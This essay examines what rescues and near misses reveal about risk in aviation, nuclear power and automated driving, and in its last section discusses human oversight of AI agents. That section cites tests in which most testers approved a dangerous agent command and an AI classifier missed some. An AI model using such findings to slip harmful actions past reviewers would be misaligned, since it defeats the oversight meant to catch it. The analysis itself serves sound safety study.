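A rescue may succeed because the crew were skilled, because the aircraft's design left them a way to recover, or because they were lucky. What to expect next time depends on which of these mattered most. Other crews may have the same skill, and other aircraft of the type will have the same design, but the next crew can't count on the same luck.

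On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst in cruise, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered losing all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance engineers, who had nothing to suggest.

The pilots found they could steer roughly by using more thrust on one wing engine than on the other. They could also partly counter the aircraft's slow pitching up and down by changing the thrust on both together. They reached Sioux City, Iowa, mostly in right-hand turns because the aircraft kept pulling right. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and right wing dropped, and the aircraft crashed on the runway and caught fire. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived. The flight did not end safely, so it was not a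 recovery by the strict definition, but the crew surely saved most of the survivors.

They were also lucky in several ways. A DC-10 training captain was on board as a passenger. After a Japanese 747 lost its hydraulics in 1985, he had wondered whether throttles alone could control an airliner and had practised it in a simulator. The weather was clear and the land was flat. Local emergency services were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available. The aircraft's design left the crew with two working engines, but it had also allowed the failure of one engine to disable every hydraulic system.

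Afterwards, the NTSB had other DC-10 pilots try the flight in a simulator. They could not control the pitching with any precision and had no direct control over the speed. The board said that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations, but it also concluded that the manoeuvre was "not trainable" and that the aircraft, although flyable, could not have landed successfully on a runway. The best estimate of another crew's chance of a safe landing was therefore close to zero.

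On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched it in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave them the best chance of survival. In its simulator trials, pilots who turned back at once reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. In one further attempt, the pilots turned back after a 35-second delay, to allow for the time needed to understand the problem, and did not reach a runway.

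The captain's judgement was excellent, and the aircraft's design helped him act on it. He started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the checklist called for it. This kept the flight computers fully powered and the stall protection working. He was also lucky that it was daylight, that ferries were nearby, and that the aircraft carried escape slides that doubled as rafts, which were not required for that flight.

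On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an A380, burst a few minutes after the aircraft left Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. The pilots needed about 50 minutes to work through the alerts, and they checked that the aircraft would stay controllable at landing speed before committing to land. They landed back at Singapore, and all 469 people on board were unhurt.

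The 1989 engine burst had left the DC-10 with no flight controls. The A380 kept enough of its controls to fly normally because its designers gave it more independent ways to power them. That gave the crew nearly two hours to think. The crew was also lucky to have two extra captains in the cockpit, one to assess the captain and one to supervise the assessor. With the second officer, there were five pilots.

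Extra pilots are surprisingly common on these flights. They helped at least four of the 14 crews that Sarter and colleagues studied, as well as the first Lion Air crew. These flights are good evidence that having more people helps in a crisis, but weaker evidence that the usual two pilots would have been enough.

### Opposite conclusions from the same record

Pilot unions conclude from such flights that crews must stay at two pilots. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued to the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't make up for a missing pilot.

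Supporters of more automation begin their argument with accidents. A 2013 FAA research presentation listed pilot error as a primary factor in 66% to 75% of accidents, and other estimates go up to 80%. In its air taxi plans, Uber reasoned that operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths.

Uber reasons from a share of accidents, which doesn't count the accidents that pilots prevented. Suppose a fleet makes 10 million flights and has ten accidents, eight of them due to pilot error. Removing the pilots would prevent at most eight accidents. But two million of those flights would have a malfunction, and if more than 1 in 250,000 of these then crashed because there was no pilot, flying would become more dangerous. Nobody knows whether the actual rate would be higher or lower than that, because no airline carries passengers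 without pilots.

The label "pilot error" also covers two different kinds of accident. In some, such as the second Lion Air flight, a fault came first and the crew failed to contain it. The fault would still have been there without a crew. In others, such as Air France 447, the pilots turned a mild problem into a fatal one. Only the second kind is clear evidence for removing pilots.

The unions' conclusion depends on the same unknown number. Software might have handled many of the malfunctions that crews handled, perhaps faster, and crews caused some of the problems they fixed. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, crews on the LOSA flights caught 52% of their errors in using the automation before these led to anything further. Removing the pilots would remove both the errors and the catches. Both sides also have money at stake, since the unions are protecting jobs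 and the airlines would save on salaries.

### Europe's study of flying with fewer pilots

EASA has come closest to testing these claims. It studied two proposals, summarised by FLYER. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would be alone at the controls for part of the flight, typically in cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot might fly the whole trip. EASA said it looked into them because of advancing technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and industry needs.

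*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results of work by Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The conclusion, as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), was that with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The main concerns were a lone pilot's workload, mistakes nobody else would catch, fatigue, sudden illness and security.

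EASA then paused its work on rules for reduced crews. Before it reconsiders, EASA wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

This result is narrower than the unions sometimes suggest. The researchers did not show that one pilot is less safe than two, and they used as their reference today's cockpit, which was designed for two pilots. But anyone who wants to change the crew must prove that the change is safe, so not being able to show equal safety was enough to stop it for now.

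Some experiments suggest that a second pilot could do part of the job from outside the cockpit. Sarter and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which crews handled abnormal situations either side by side or in separate rooms with a voice link. Measured performance and workload differed little, but the separated pilots were less sure who was doing what and preferred to fly together. The experiment tested two pilots working apart, so it provides little evidence about one pilot with a computer, or about a second pilot on the ground helping several aircraft at once.

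The dispute continues. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two people in the cockpit. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes eMCO as a live proposal from manufacturers, backed by some airlines.

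EASA is working towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Htin (2026) reports in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* that since 29 September the FAA has required two pilots on certain Cessna Citation business jets that some pilots could previously fly alone.

Fatigue may be the hardest objection to answer. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports that 76% of 7,200 surveyed pilots said they had briefly and involuntarily fallen asleep on duty in the past month. A pilots' association commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. Even if the true share is half as large, a pilot alone in cruise would sometimes be asleep with nobody there to notice. An advocate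 of automation could reply that pilot fatigue is a reason to automate, since machines don't get tired.

### Needing pilots does not make the design sound

Much of the argument confuses whether aircraft need people with whether the design around those people is good. A Scandinavian Airlines flight in December 1991 badly needed its pilots, but the aircraft also had a feature that worked against them. Soon after take-off from Stockholm, ice from the wings damaged both engines, and the right one began to surge. The captain reduced its thrust, but an automatic system that neither he nor his airline knew about increased the thrust of the engines without alerting the crew. Both engines failed. The pilots came down in a snowy field, using the treetops to slow the descent, and everyone survived.

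It is just as mistaken to conclude from a design weakness that pilots should be removed. In 1988 heavy rain and hail shut down both engines of a TACA Boeing 737, and the crew landed it on a grass levee near New Orleans. The NTSB blamed the storm, the design of the engines and FAA standards that had not allowed for so much water. The remedy was an engine that would keep running in a storm, and the number of pilots on board was irrelevant to it.

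Safety-II doesn't really conflict with this. Holbrook and colleagues write that operators regularly compensate for design flaws, which adds to their workload and leaves them vulnerable to outcomes nobody predicted. By their account, a recovery can reflect well on the crew and still be a reason to change the aircraft.

The two camps disagree mainly about faults that nobody has foreseen. Sarter and colleagues doubt that software can handle them, because they think it lacks common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. They drew on articles from around 2020 and 2021, and AI has improved so much since then that this part of their case is now weak. A better objection is that somebody would have to show in advance that the system replacing the crew handles such faults at least as well as crews do, and nobody has measured how well crews handle them.

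Engineers can learn from a rescue without taking either side in the debate over automation, as they did after United 232. The manufacturer added a valve to the DC-10 to preserve some hydraulic control after similar damage. NASA also developed software that steers an airliner with engine thrust alone, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. The software reliably did what no crew could train to do by hand, while a pilot still chose where to go. It never entered airline service.

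## How should a recovery be counted?

After a crew saves a flight, the airline or the regulator has to decide how seriously to take the event. Damage is the easiest measure, but most recoveries cause none. The crew who had autothrottle trouble on the way to Damascus landed their 737 undamaged the day before the same aircraft crashed at Amsterdam. Several methods are meant to measure how close an event came to an accident, whatever its outcome. They all require an estimate of what a crew would have done, and good data on that are scarce.

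### What was left to prevent an accident?

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the European Risk Classification Scheme, which national authorities and EASA have applied since January 2021. It grades the risk of an event "and not its actual outcome". An analyst works through four steps:

1. Decide the worst accident the event was likely to lead to and how many people might have died. This gives a letter, such as X for more than 100 deaths or S for 20 to 100.
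2. Find the barrier that stopped the event from becoming that accident, from an ordered list of eight.
3. Judge which barriers further down the list would still have worked if that one had failed, and add up the weights of all the barriers that held or remained. Barriers higher up the list count for nothing, because the event had already got past them.
4. Convert the sum into a score from 0 (the accident happened) to 9.

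In an example using the invented spoiler function, an airliner carrying 170 people has just taken off when its only gust sensor sticks and the spoilers rise. A warning sounds, a pilot presses the switch, and the aircraft climbs away. The worst likely accident is a loss of control with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X.

| Barrier, in order | Weight | In this event |
|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft and equipment | 5 | Failed: one sensor could raise the spoilers |
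| Planning before the flight | 2 | Did not prevent it |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 | Did not prevent it |
| Awareness and action | 2 | The pilots noticed nothing before the warning |
| Warning systems and the response to them | 3 | Stopped the accident |
| Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain |
| Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain |
| Low energy | 1 | Does not apply to a loss of control |

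The last barriers add up to 5, which converts to a score of 3, so the event is an X3, in the yellow band for elevated risk. The passengers would also have landed unharmed in two other versions of the event, but the scores would have been different. If the pilots had missed the warning and pulled up just above the ground, late recovery would have been the barrier that held. The sum would be 2 and the event an X1, well inside the red band. If a second sensor had kept the spoilers down, the sum would be 17 and the event an X9, in the green band.

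The scheme also gives each score a weight so that authorities can add events together. The weight falls tenfold with each step, from a million for an X0, which is an actual accident, to 1,000 for an X3. If these weights reflected probabilities, about one X3 event in 1,000 would end in an accident. The invented fleet has 15 X3 events a year, so it would have a crash about every 67 years. If one crew in 100 failed, it would have a crash about every seven years. The analyst cannot tell from the scheme which figure is closer, because the weights are set by convention and not based on measurements of crews.

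Small judgements can also change the colour. Another analyst might decide that neither a late recovery nor luck could have saved an aircraft so close to the ground. The sum would then be 3, making the event an X2 and changing its colour from yellow to red. An analyst who counts late recovery as a remaining barrier also has to assume that the crew would have managed it.

Even so, the scheme is much better than counting safe landings. Late recovery has the lowest weight, so even a skillful last-second save earns the aircraft almost no credit.

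### How the US nuclear regulator counts close calls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a probability instead of a score. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which covers the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core. They change the model to match what broke and run it again.

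If a pump was out of order for three months and nothing else happened, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how much the chance of core damage rose during that time. If the plant lost outside power or the reactor shut down unexpectedly, the NRC calculates the chance of core damage given that event. A result of at least one in a million generally makes the event a "precursor". At one in 1,000 it becomes a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress.

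The analysts first estimate the risk without crediting operators with restoring any failed equipment. Then they adjust the estimate for what the operators could have done. The difference between the two estimates shows how much of the plant's safety depended on people. For the Lion Air flight that landed, the first estimate would have put the probability of a crash close to 100 percent. The second would have depended almost entirely on how often crews find the cutout switches in time.

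This method also counts plant faults that required no recovery. The Amsterdam 737 recorded 148 false heights in ten months, many with no noticeable effect. An analyst using the NRC's approach could have treated the faulty altimeter as a degraded condition for that whole period, even if it had never caused the throttles to close.

The programme grew partly out of a recovery that came before an accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and reactor coolant escaped until the operators realised what had happened and stopped the leak. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there didn't recognise the problem for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. After the first event, engineers at the company that built both reactors warned in memos that operators might turn off the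 emergency cooling too soon, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

The NRC set up the programme after the accident and put the 1977 event at one in 1,000, the lowest figure that counts as significant. That looks low because the event recurred within 18 months and ended much worse, though a single accident can't prove the figure wrong.

The NRC lists 24 significant precursors from January 1974 until Three Mile Island. Their probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.9, so about one core-damage accident would be expected, and one occurred. Most of the total comes from a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama (0.4) and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (0.3). The analysts made these estimates afterwards, so the close match doesn't prove that they could have predicted the accident. But counting only core damage before March 1979 would have missed nearly all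 of this risk.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows the same imbalance in recent data. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so a yearly count of precursors could fall while the risk rose.

Aviation regulators could fairly easily do the calculation in the same order. The second figure would be harder to get, because an airliner's safety analysis may assume that the crew succeeds. Someone would first have to estimate how likely the crew is to fail.

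### Can analysts predict how often a crew will fail?

Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for estimating how often people will fail at a task. One of them, SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts with a 1-in-100 chance of failing to diagnose a problem. The analyst multiplies this for bad conditions, for example by 10 if there is barely enough time, by 2 for high stress and by 5 if the situation is highly complex. When three or more conditions are bad, a correction keeps the result below 100%. If *F* is the product of the multipliers:

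**chance of a failed diagnosis = 0.01*F* / (0.01(*F* − 1) + 1)**

Suppose two analysts assess a false angle-of-attack reading on the original 737 MAX. The first thinks the crew have barely enough time, high stress and a highly complex situation. These ratings make *F* 100, so the chance of failure is about 50%. The second agrees about the stress but thinks the time is adequate and the complexity moderate. With only two bad conditions, the second analyst multiplies 1% by 2 and by 2 again, which gives 4%. The two answers differ by a factor of about twelve, yet before the accidents it would have been hard to show that either analyst was unreasonable.

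SPAR-H starts from a value of 1 in 100, the same figure the FAA assumed for MAX crews after the Lion Air crash. In SPAR-H, that value applies to a diagnosis made with enough time and under ordinary stress and complexity. The FAA may have reached its figure another way, and it expected its directive to help. But a crew with a rattling control column and disagreeing airspeeds is not working in ordinary conditions.

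Researchers in Norway have compared such predictions with the performance of real control-room crews in a nuclear simulator. For the same task, different teams of analysts often gave probabilities that differed by a factor of ten or more. The analysts were somewhat better at identifying which tasks crews would find hard. So these methods are useful for finding the conditions that make a failure likely, and for giving a range. A single number from them is hard to defend unless somebody has tested it on crews.

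### Testing crews without telling them

Research on surprise suggests that a fair test would use ordinary airline pilots, including new first officers and some with weak training records, because those pilots will fly the aircraft too. They would believe the simulator session was about something else. The fault would appear while they were busy, at a point in the flight that left little time to respond, and it would set off every alert it would set off in service. The engineers would write down beforehand what counts as a failure.

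A test like this doesn't need to be enormous, since 30 crews flying four-hour sessions would take 120 hours of simulator time. If one crew in ten would fail, the test would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. It couldn't confirm a failure rate as low as 1 in 100, because even if no crew failed, the upper bound on the rate would be just under 10%.

If three of the 30 crews fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. That interval is wide, but the result would be enough to reject an assumed rate of 1 in 100, because at that rate three or more failures would occur in only about one such test in 300.

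The response times are useful even if every crew succeeds. If a fault leaves crews 40 seconds to act and the slowest takes 38, the engineers should expect a slightly slower crew to fail. A test of this kind could have checked Boeing's expected reaction time of three seconds.

Simulator tests have limits that testing more crews won't remove. Pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong and that it can't kill them, and it is hard to surprise the same pilot twice. The manufacturer also has to think of the right fault to test. When Boeing tested MCAS, it left out the false sensor reading that would trigger the malfunction. Real recoveries can reveal these omissions. If the recorder from a real flight shows that a crew took minutes to do what test crews did in seconds, the engineers should find out why before they count that flight as support for their assumption.

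### What has changed since the 737 MAX crashes

In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations about how crews are assumed to respond. In three, it asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider its assumptions for the MAX in light of all the alerts a crew might face, to do the same for other US-certified airliners, and to encourage foreign regulators to follow. In two more, it asked for proper methods of checking such assumptions and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two concerned tools that help a crew decide which of several alerts to deal with first.

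The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the safety assessment for a significant change to an existing airliner to account for realistic pilot response times. It also requires pilots with varying experience, from airlines that expect to fly the aircraft, to take part in its operational evaluation. The act also called for research on human factors in aircraft design and certification.

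Congress also ordered an outside review of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which the FAA uses to decide how urgently to correct a fault in aircraft already in service. The FAA's 2018 projection for the MAX was based on this method. The National Academies' review, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), called for data on how crews perform and for the FAA to state the uncertainty in its results. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* counted 13 recommendations, with deadlines of six to 18 months.

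The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the method's output as "a very precise set of numbers" and says that subjective judgements had replaced data. The projection of 15.4 fatal MAX accidents, for example, was given to three significant figures but depended on a crew failure probability that nobody had measured. The FAA told the newspaper that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was reviewing the report.

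In its revised safety-assessment guidance of 2024, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider a late or missing response, but it still lets them assume that crews succeed at a manageable task. Five years after the NTSB asked for better methods of checking that assumption, manufacturers still did not have to measure how often crews fail.

Progress on alerts has been more concrete. The 2020 act set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss it, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them. In return, Congress required Boeing to add a further check on the angle-of-attack readings. It also required a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, so that a crew with a bad sensor could at least stop the control column from shaking while they work out what is wrong.

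### Close encounters over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. Although the collision did not begin with a failure of automation, it is relevant here because thousands of earlier close encounters in the same airspace had ended safely, and US authorities and airlines had records of them.

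The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compares several of these records, which give very different impressions:

| What was counted near the airport | How often |
|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | 5.6 a month |
| Cockpit collision system told pilots to climb or descend | About 15 a month |
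| Airline pilots reported a close call with a helicopter | About 18 a year |
| Army staff reported a near miss | None |

A count of the cockpit collision system's instructions to climb or descend leaves out encounters below 900 feet, where the system gives none. By that count, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. But the helicopter route there passed under the jets' landing path and had a height limit of 200 feet. About half of the helicopter flights on that stretch went above the limit at least once, and so did the helicopter in the collision. At low heights the system could still alert pilots to nearby traffic, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record those alerts for later analysis.

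The FAA also had an automated system that flagged risky encounters for people to review. It flagged 874 around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as near midair collisions. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and usually nobody had. The main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart at the airport in good weather was visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and accepts responsibility for avoiding it. No minimum distance applies in that case.

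Little besides visual separation kept the helicopters and jets apart. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would be about 75 feet from a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep the two at least 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart, which would often have meant holding helicopters or sending jets around. Over time, some helicopter crews began to report traffic in sight before they had found it. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's crew apparently never realised they were about to hit the jet. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

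Unlike a plain count, the European scheme considers how many people an accident could have killed and which barriers stood in its way. Suppose a helicopter crew see a jet of this size and steer around it. The worst likely accident would kill between 20 and 100 people, so the letter is S, and the crew's awareness is the barrier that held. An analyst who assumes the warnings would have worked as a backup adds up 7 points and rates the event S4, with a value of 50. An analyst who thinks the warnings would have been useless at that height adds up 4 points and rates it S2, with a value of 5,000.

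The data from October 2021 to December 2024 include 85 encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. They add up to 4,250 if each is scored at S4 and 425,000 if each is scored at S2, which is almost as much as the 500,000 for an actual collision. This is only an illustration, because the radar data don't show which crews had seen each other and some of the airliners were larger. The hundredfold difference comes from counting what would have happened if the pilots had not looked in the right direction.

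*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that close encounters had no standard definition and that successive estimates had conflicted. The NTSB recommended that the FAA create an objective definition and a public database, and that it promptly tell everyone involved when a close encounter occurs. Helicopter operators had largely been unaware that they were setting off collision alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

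Better data would help, but tower staff had already used incident reports to identify a hotspot where the collision later happened. They had proposed changes to the helicopter routes but met resistance within the FAA's air traffic organisation.

### What careful counting costs

Treating every recovery as a warning would produce many false alarms. Controllers at the airport were used to these. Their radar system alerts them when aircraft may collide, and the NTSB cites research suggesting that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, the alert could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions. Safety analysts could become just as tired of warnings if they had to investigate all 390 encounters a month, or about 13 a day.

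The NRC filters event reports in stages. According to Hunter, a first check against fixed criteria removed 141 of 165 reports in 2024 and left 24 for closer analysis. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on choosing the right criteria. A filter based on damage, or on how far an aircraft strayed from its flight path, would have removed most of the recoveries before Air France 447.

Scoring is also subjective. An FAA safety manager told investigators that two people may disagree about how likely a collision was in the same encounter. An authority could have two analysts score each serious event separately and publish both results, which would at least show how much the scores depend on opinion. Objective measures, such as distance, avoid this subjectivity but do not show why the aircraft missed each other.

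A more serious danger is that people stop reporting. A crew who describe a save often also have to describe their own mistake. US reporting programmes for pilots and controllers therefore generally protect them from discipline, with exceptions such as gross negligence and intentional falsification. That protection may not be enough if people don't trust their managers. Price reported that staff at the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. If airlines used a bad risk score against the crew involved, they would probably receive fewer reports, which would make the aircraft look safer. Flight recorders can fill some of the gaps, but pilots will accept that monitoring more readily if the airline keeps the data out of personnel decisions.

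Finally, a fix can create new problems. Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical spoiler function adds a second sensor and makes the function switch off whenever the two disagree. If each sensor misreads once in 200,000 hours, the fleet would have about 30 disagreements a year instead of 15 dangerous events. That is an improvement, but crews get more alerts and another checklist, and the software that compares the sensors can also have faults. On the 737, the altimeter comparison didn't always work, and MCAS was itself added to fix a handling problem.

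A high risk score is therefore a reason to investigate. The best remedy may be to remove something, as the FAA did six weeks after the collision in Washington, when it took the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport off its charts.

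## Does the argument hold for AI systems that people supervise?

Many organisations that use AI for risky work rely on a person to watch it, approve its actions or correct its mistakes, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. People can misread a record of errors caught this way just as they can misread a record of pilots' recoveries. Each catch shows that the AI system made an error and that someone noticed it that time. It doesn't show how often people miss such errors or whether the system will make worse ones.

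The record of people supervising AI systems can be even less informative, because it may leave out their failures. If a reviewer lets an AI system delete the wrong files or turn down a sound loan application, the mistake may never be discovered, whereas an airline crew's failure to recover usually results in a wreck and an investigation.

It also matters whether the system needs a person's approval before it acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares supervisors to a gate if the system cannot act until they approve, and to a switch if it acts by default and they can only step in. A pilot watching an autopilot is a switch, while a programmer who approves each command before an AI system runs it is a gate. The pilot's supervision fails if the pilot doesn't step in soon enough, but the programmer's can fail even when there is no time limit.

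### AI in aviation

EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation into four levels. At level 0, AI collects and analyses information with no link to decisions, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, much as an autopilot does now. At level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or absent.

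EASA wants people to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, responsibility, and ways to override the system and recover. It writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also suggests that regulators ask whether the role an applicant expects people to play is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Boeing would have had difficulty showing that the role its MCAS assessment expected pilots to play was realistic.

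Under another part of EASA's approach, AI tools that aviation companies use may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. That is reasonable if the verification is real, but it could repeat an old problem with assumed crew responses, because a promised human check reduces the scrutiny of the tool. An engineer who has found nothing wrong in 900 AI-written inspection reports may only glance at the next hundred.

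Europe's rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each field of aviation. AI that assists aircrew is still mostly exploratory, so there is hardly any record of crews catching its errors.

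### Safety drivers, takeovers and remote helpers

Automated cars have a longer record. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The driver had been looking at a phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

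Uber relied on the driver to step in when the software failed, but it had made that job harder. Some months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking during automated driving. The NTSB listed the driver's distraction first among the causes, but it also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

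Developers and regulators have often measured progress by counting takeovers, when a safety driver takes control of the car. California has required companies to report them for years. But a driver takes over only after noticing something. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. An attentive driver who catches 95 of them takes over about once every 1,050 miles. If the driver becomes less attentive and catches only 60, takeovers drop to about one every 1,670 miles. The car seems to have improved by more than half, but it is still making the same number of mistakes, and the driver now misses 40 of them instead of five. Most of those 40 will do no harm, because the road happens to be clear.

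The count can also be too high, since a cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has replayed takeovers in simulation to estimate what would have happened without them. In 2020 it published results for 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Its cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations suggested there would have been another 29 if the drivers had not stepped in. This is close to the nuclear regulator's method of estimating the risk as if the operators did not intervene, although the simulation relies on assumptions about how other people on the road would have reacted.

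Cars without a safety driver can still depend on people. Remote workers respond to a car's requests for guidance in uncertain situations, and one worker may serve many cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first. The company later said the outage had caused a spike in these requests. Some cars stood in the road while waiting for a response.

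Suppose one helper covers 30 cars, and each needs a minute of help every two hours. The helper is busy only a quarter of the time, so an ordinary day gives little warning of what happens when a single event stops ten of the cars at once. The tenth car then waits nine minutes for help. Waiting is at least safer for a car, which can stop, than for an airliner in flight. But some decisions leave no time for help. Baum and Laux point out that automatic emergency braking is too fast for a person to correct, so people can influence it only by setting its limits beforehand.

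### People who approve what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that uses tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

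Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

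This closely resembles the unannounced test that could check an assumed crew response, but with far more people than any airline could put through a simulator. The sample is large enough to place the true rate for such testers between about 12% and 16%. It is weaker evidence about other people, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer guarding her own files would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it was about to replace most of these approvals with an automatic check.

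Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of such requests. Little can be concluded from that figure alone, because most of the requests are harmless and approving them is correct. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which is more informative. People seem quite able to disagree with an agent when they are asked about the whole task, and only occasionally.

Because the catch rate is low, a record of catches can make supervision look more effective than it is. If a company's developers refused 14 dangerous commands last year, and caught them at the same rate as the testers, then the agent proposed about 103 and the developers approved the other 89. A manager who saw only the 14 refusals might well conclude that the supervision was working.

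Anthropic's automatic check, itself an AI system, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. If their failures had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. So people did worse on the commands the check missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. Some commands are apparently harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous, just as some inputs were harder for the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment to process correctly.

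People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

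That may well be right, and it is the best evidence that experienced users have not stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for an interruption, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People interrupt when they can see the work going badly. They would not have that reason to stop a harmful command in a task that otherwise seemed to be going well.

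### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit or help to run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise what the overseers must be able to do:

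- watch for anomalies
- stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the system too much
- interpret its output
- intervene, or override, reverse or disregard what it produces

Baum and Laux read the article as requiring a real ability to intervene, so merely giving someone a button is not enough. The organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the act creates no licence for overseers and sets no share of errors that they should catch.

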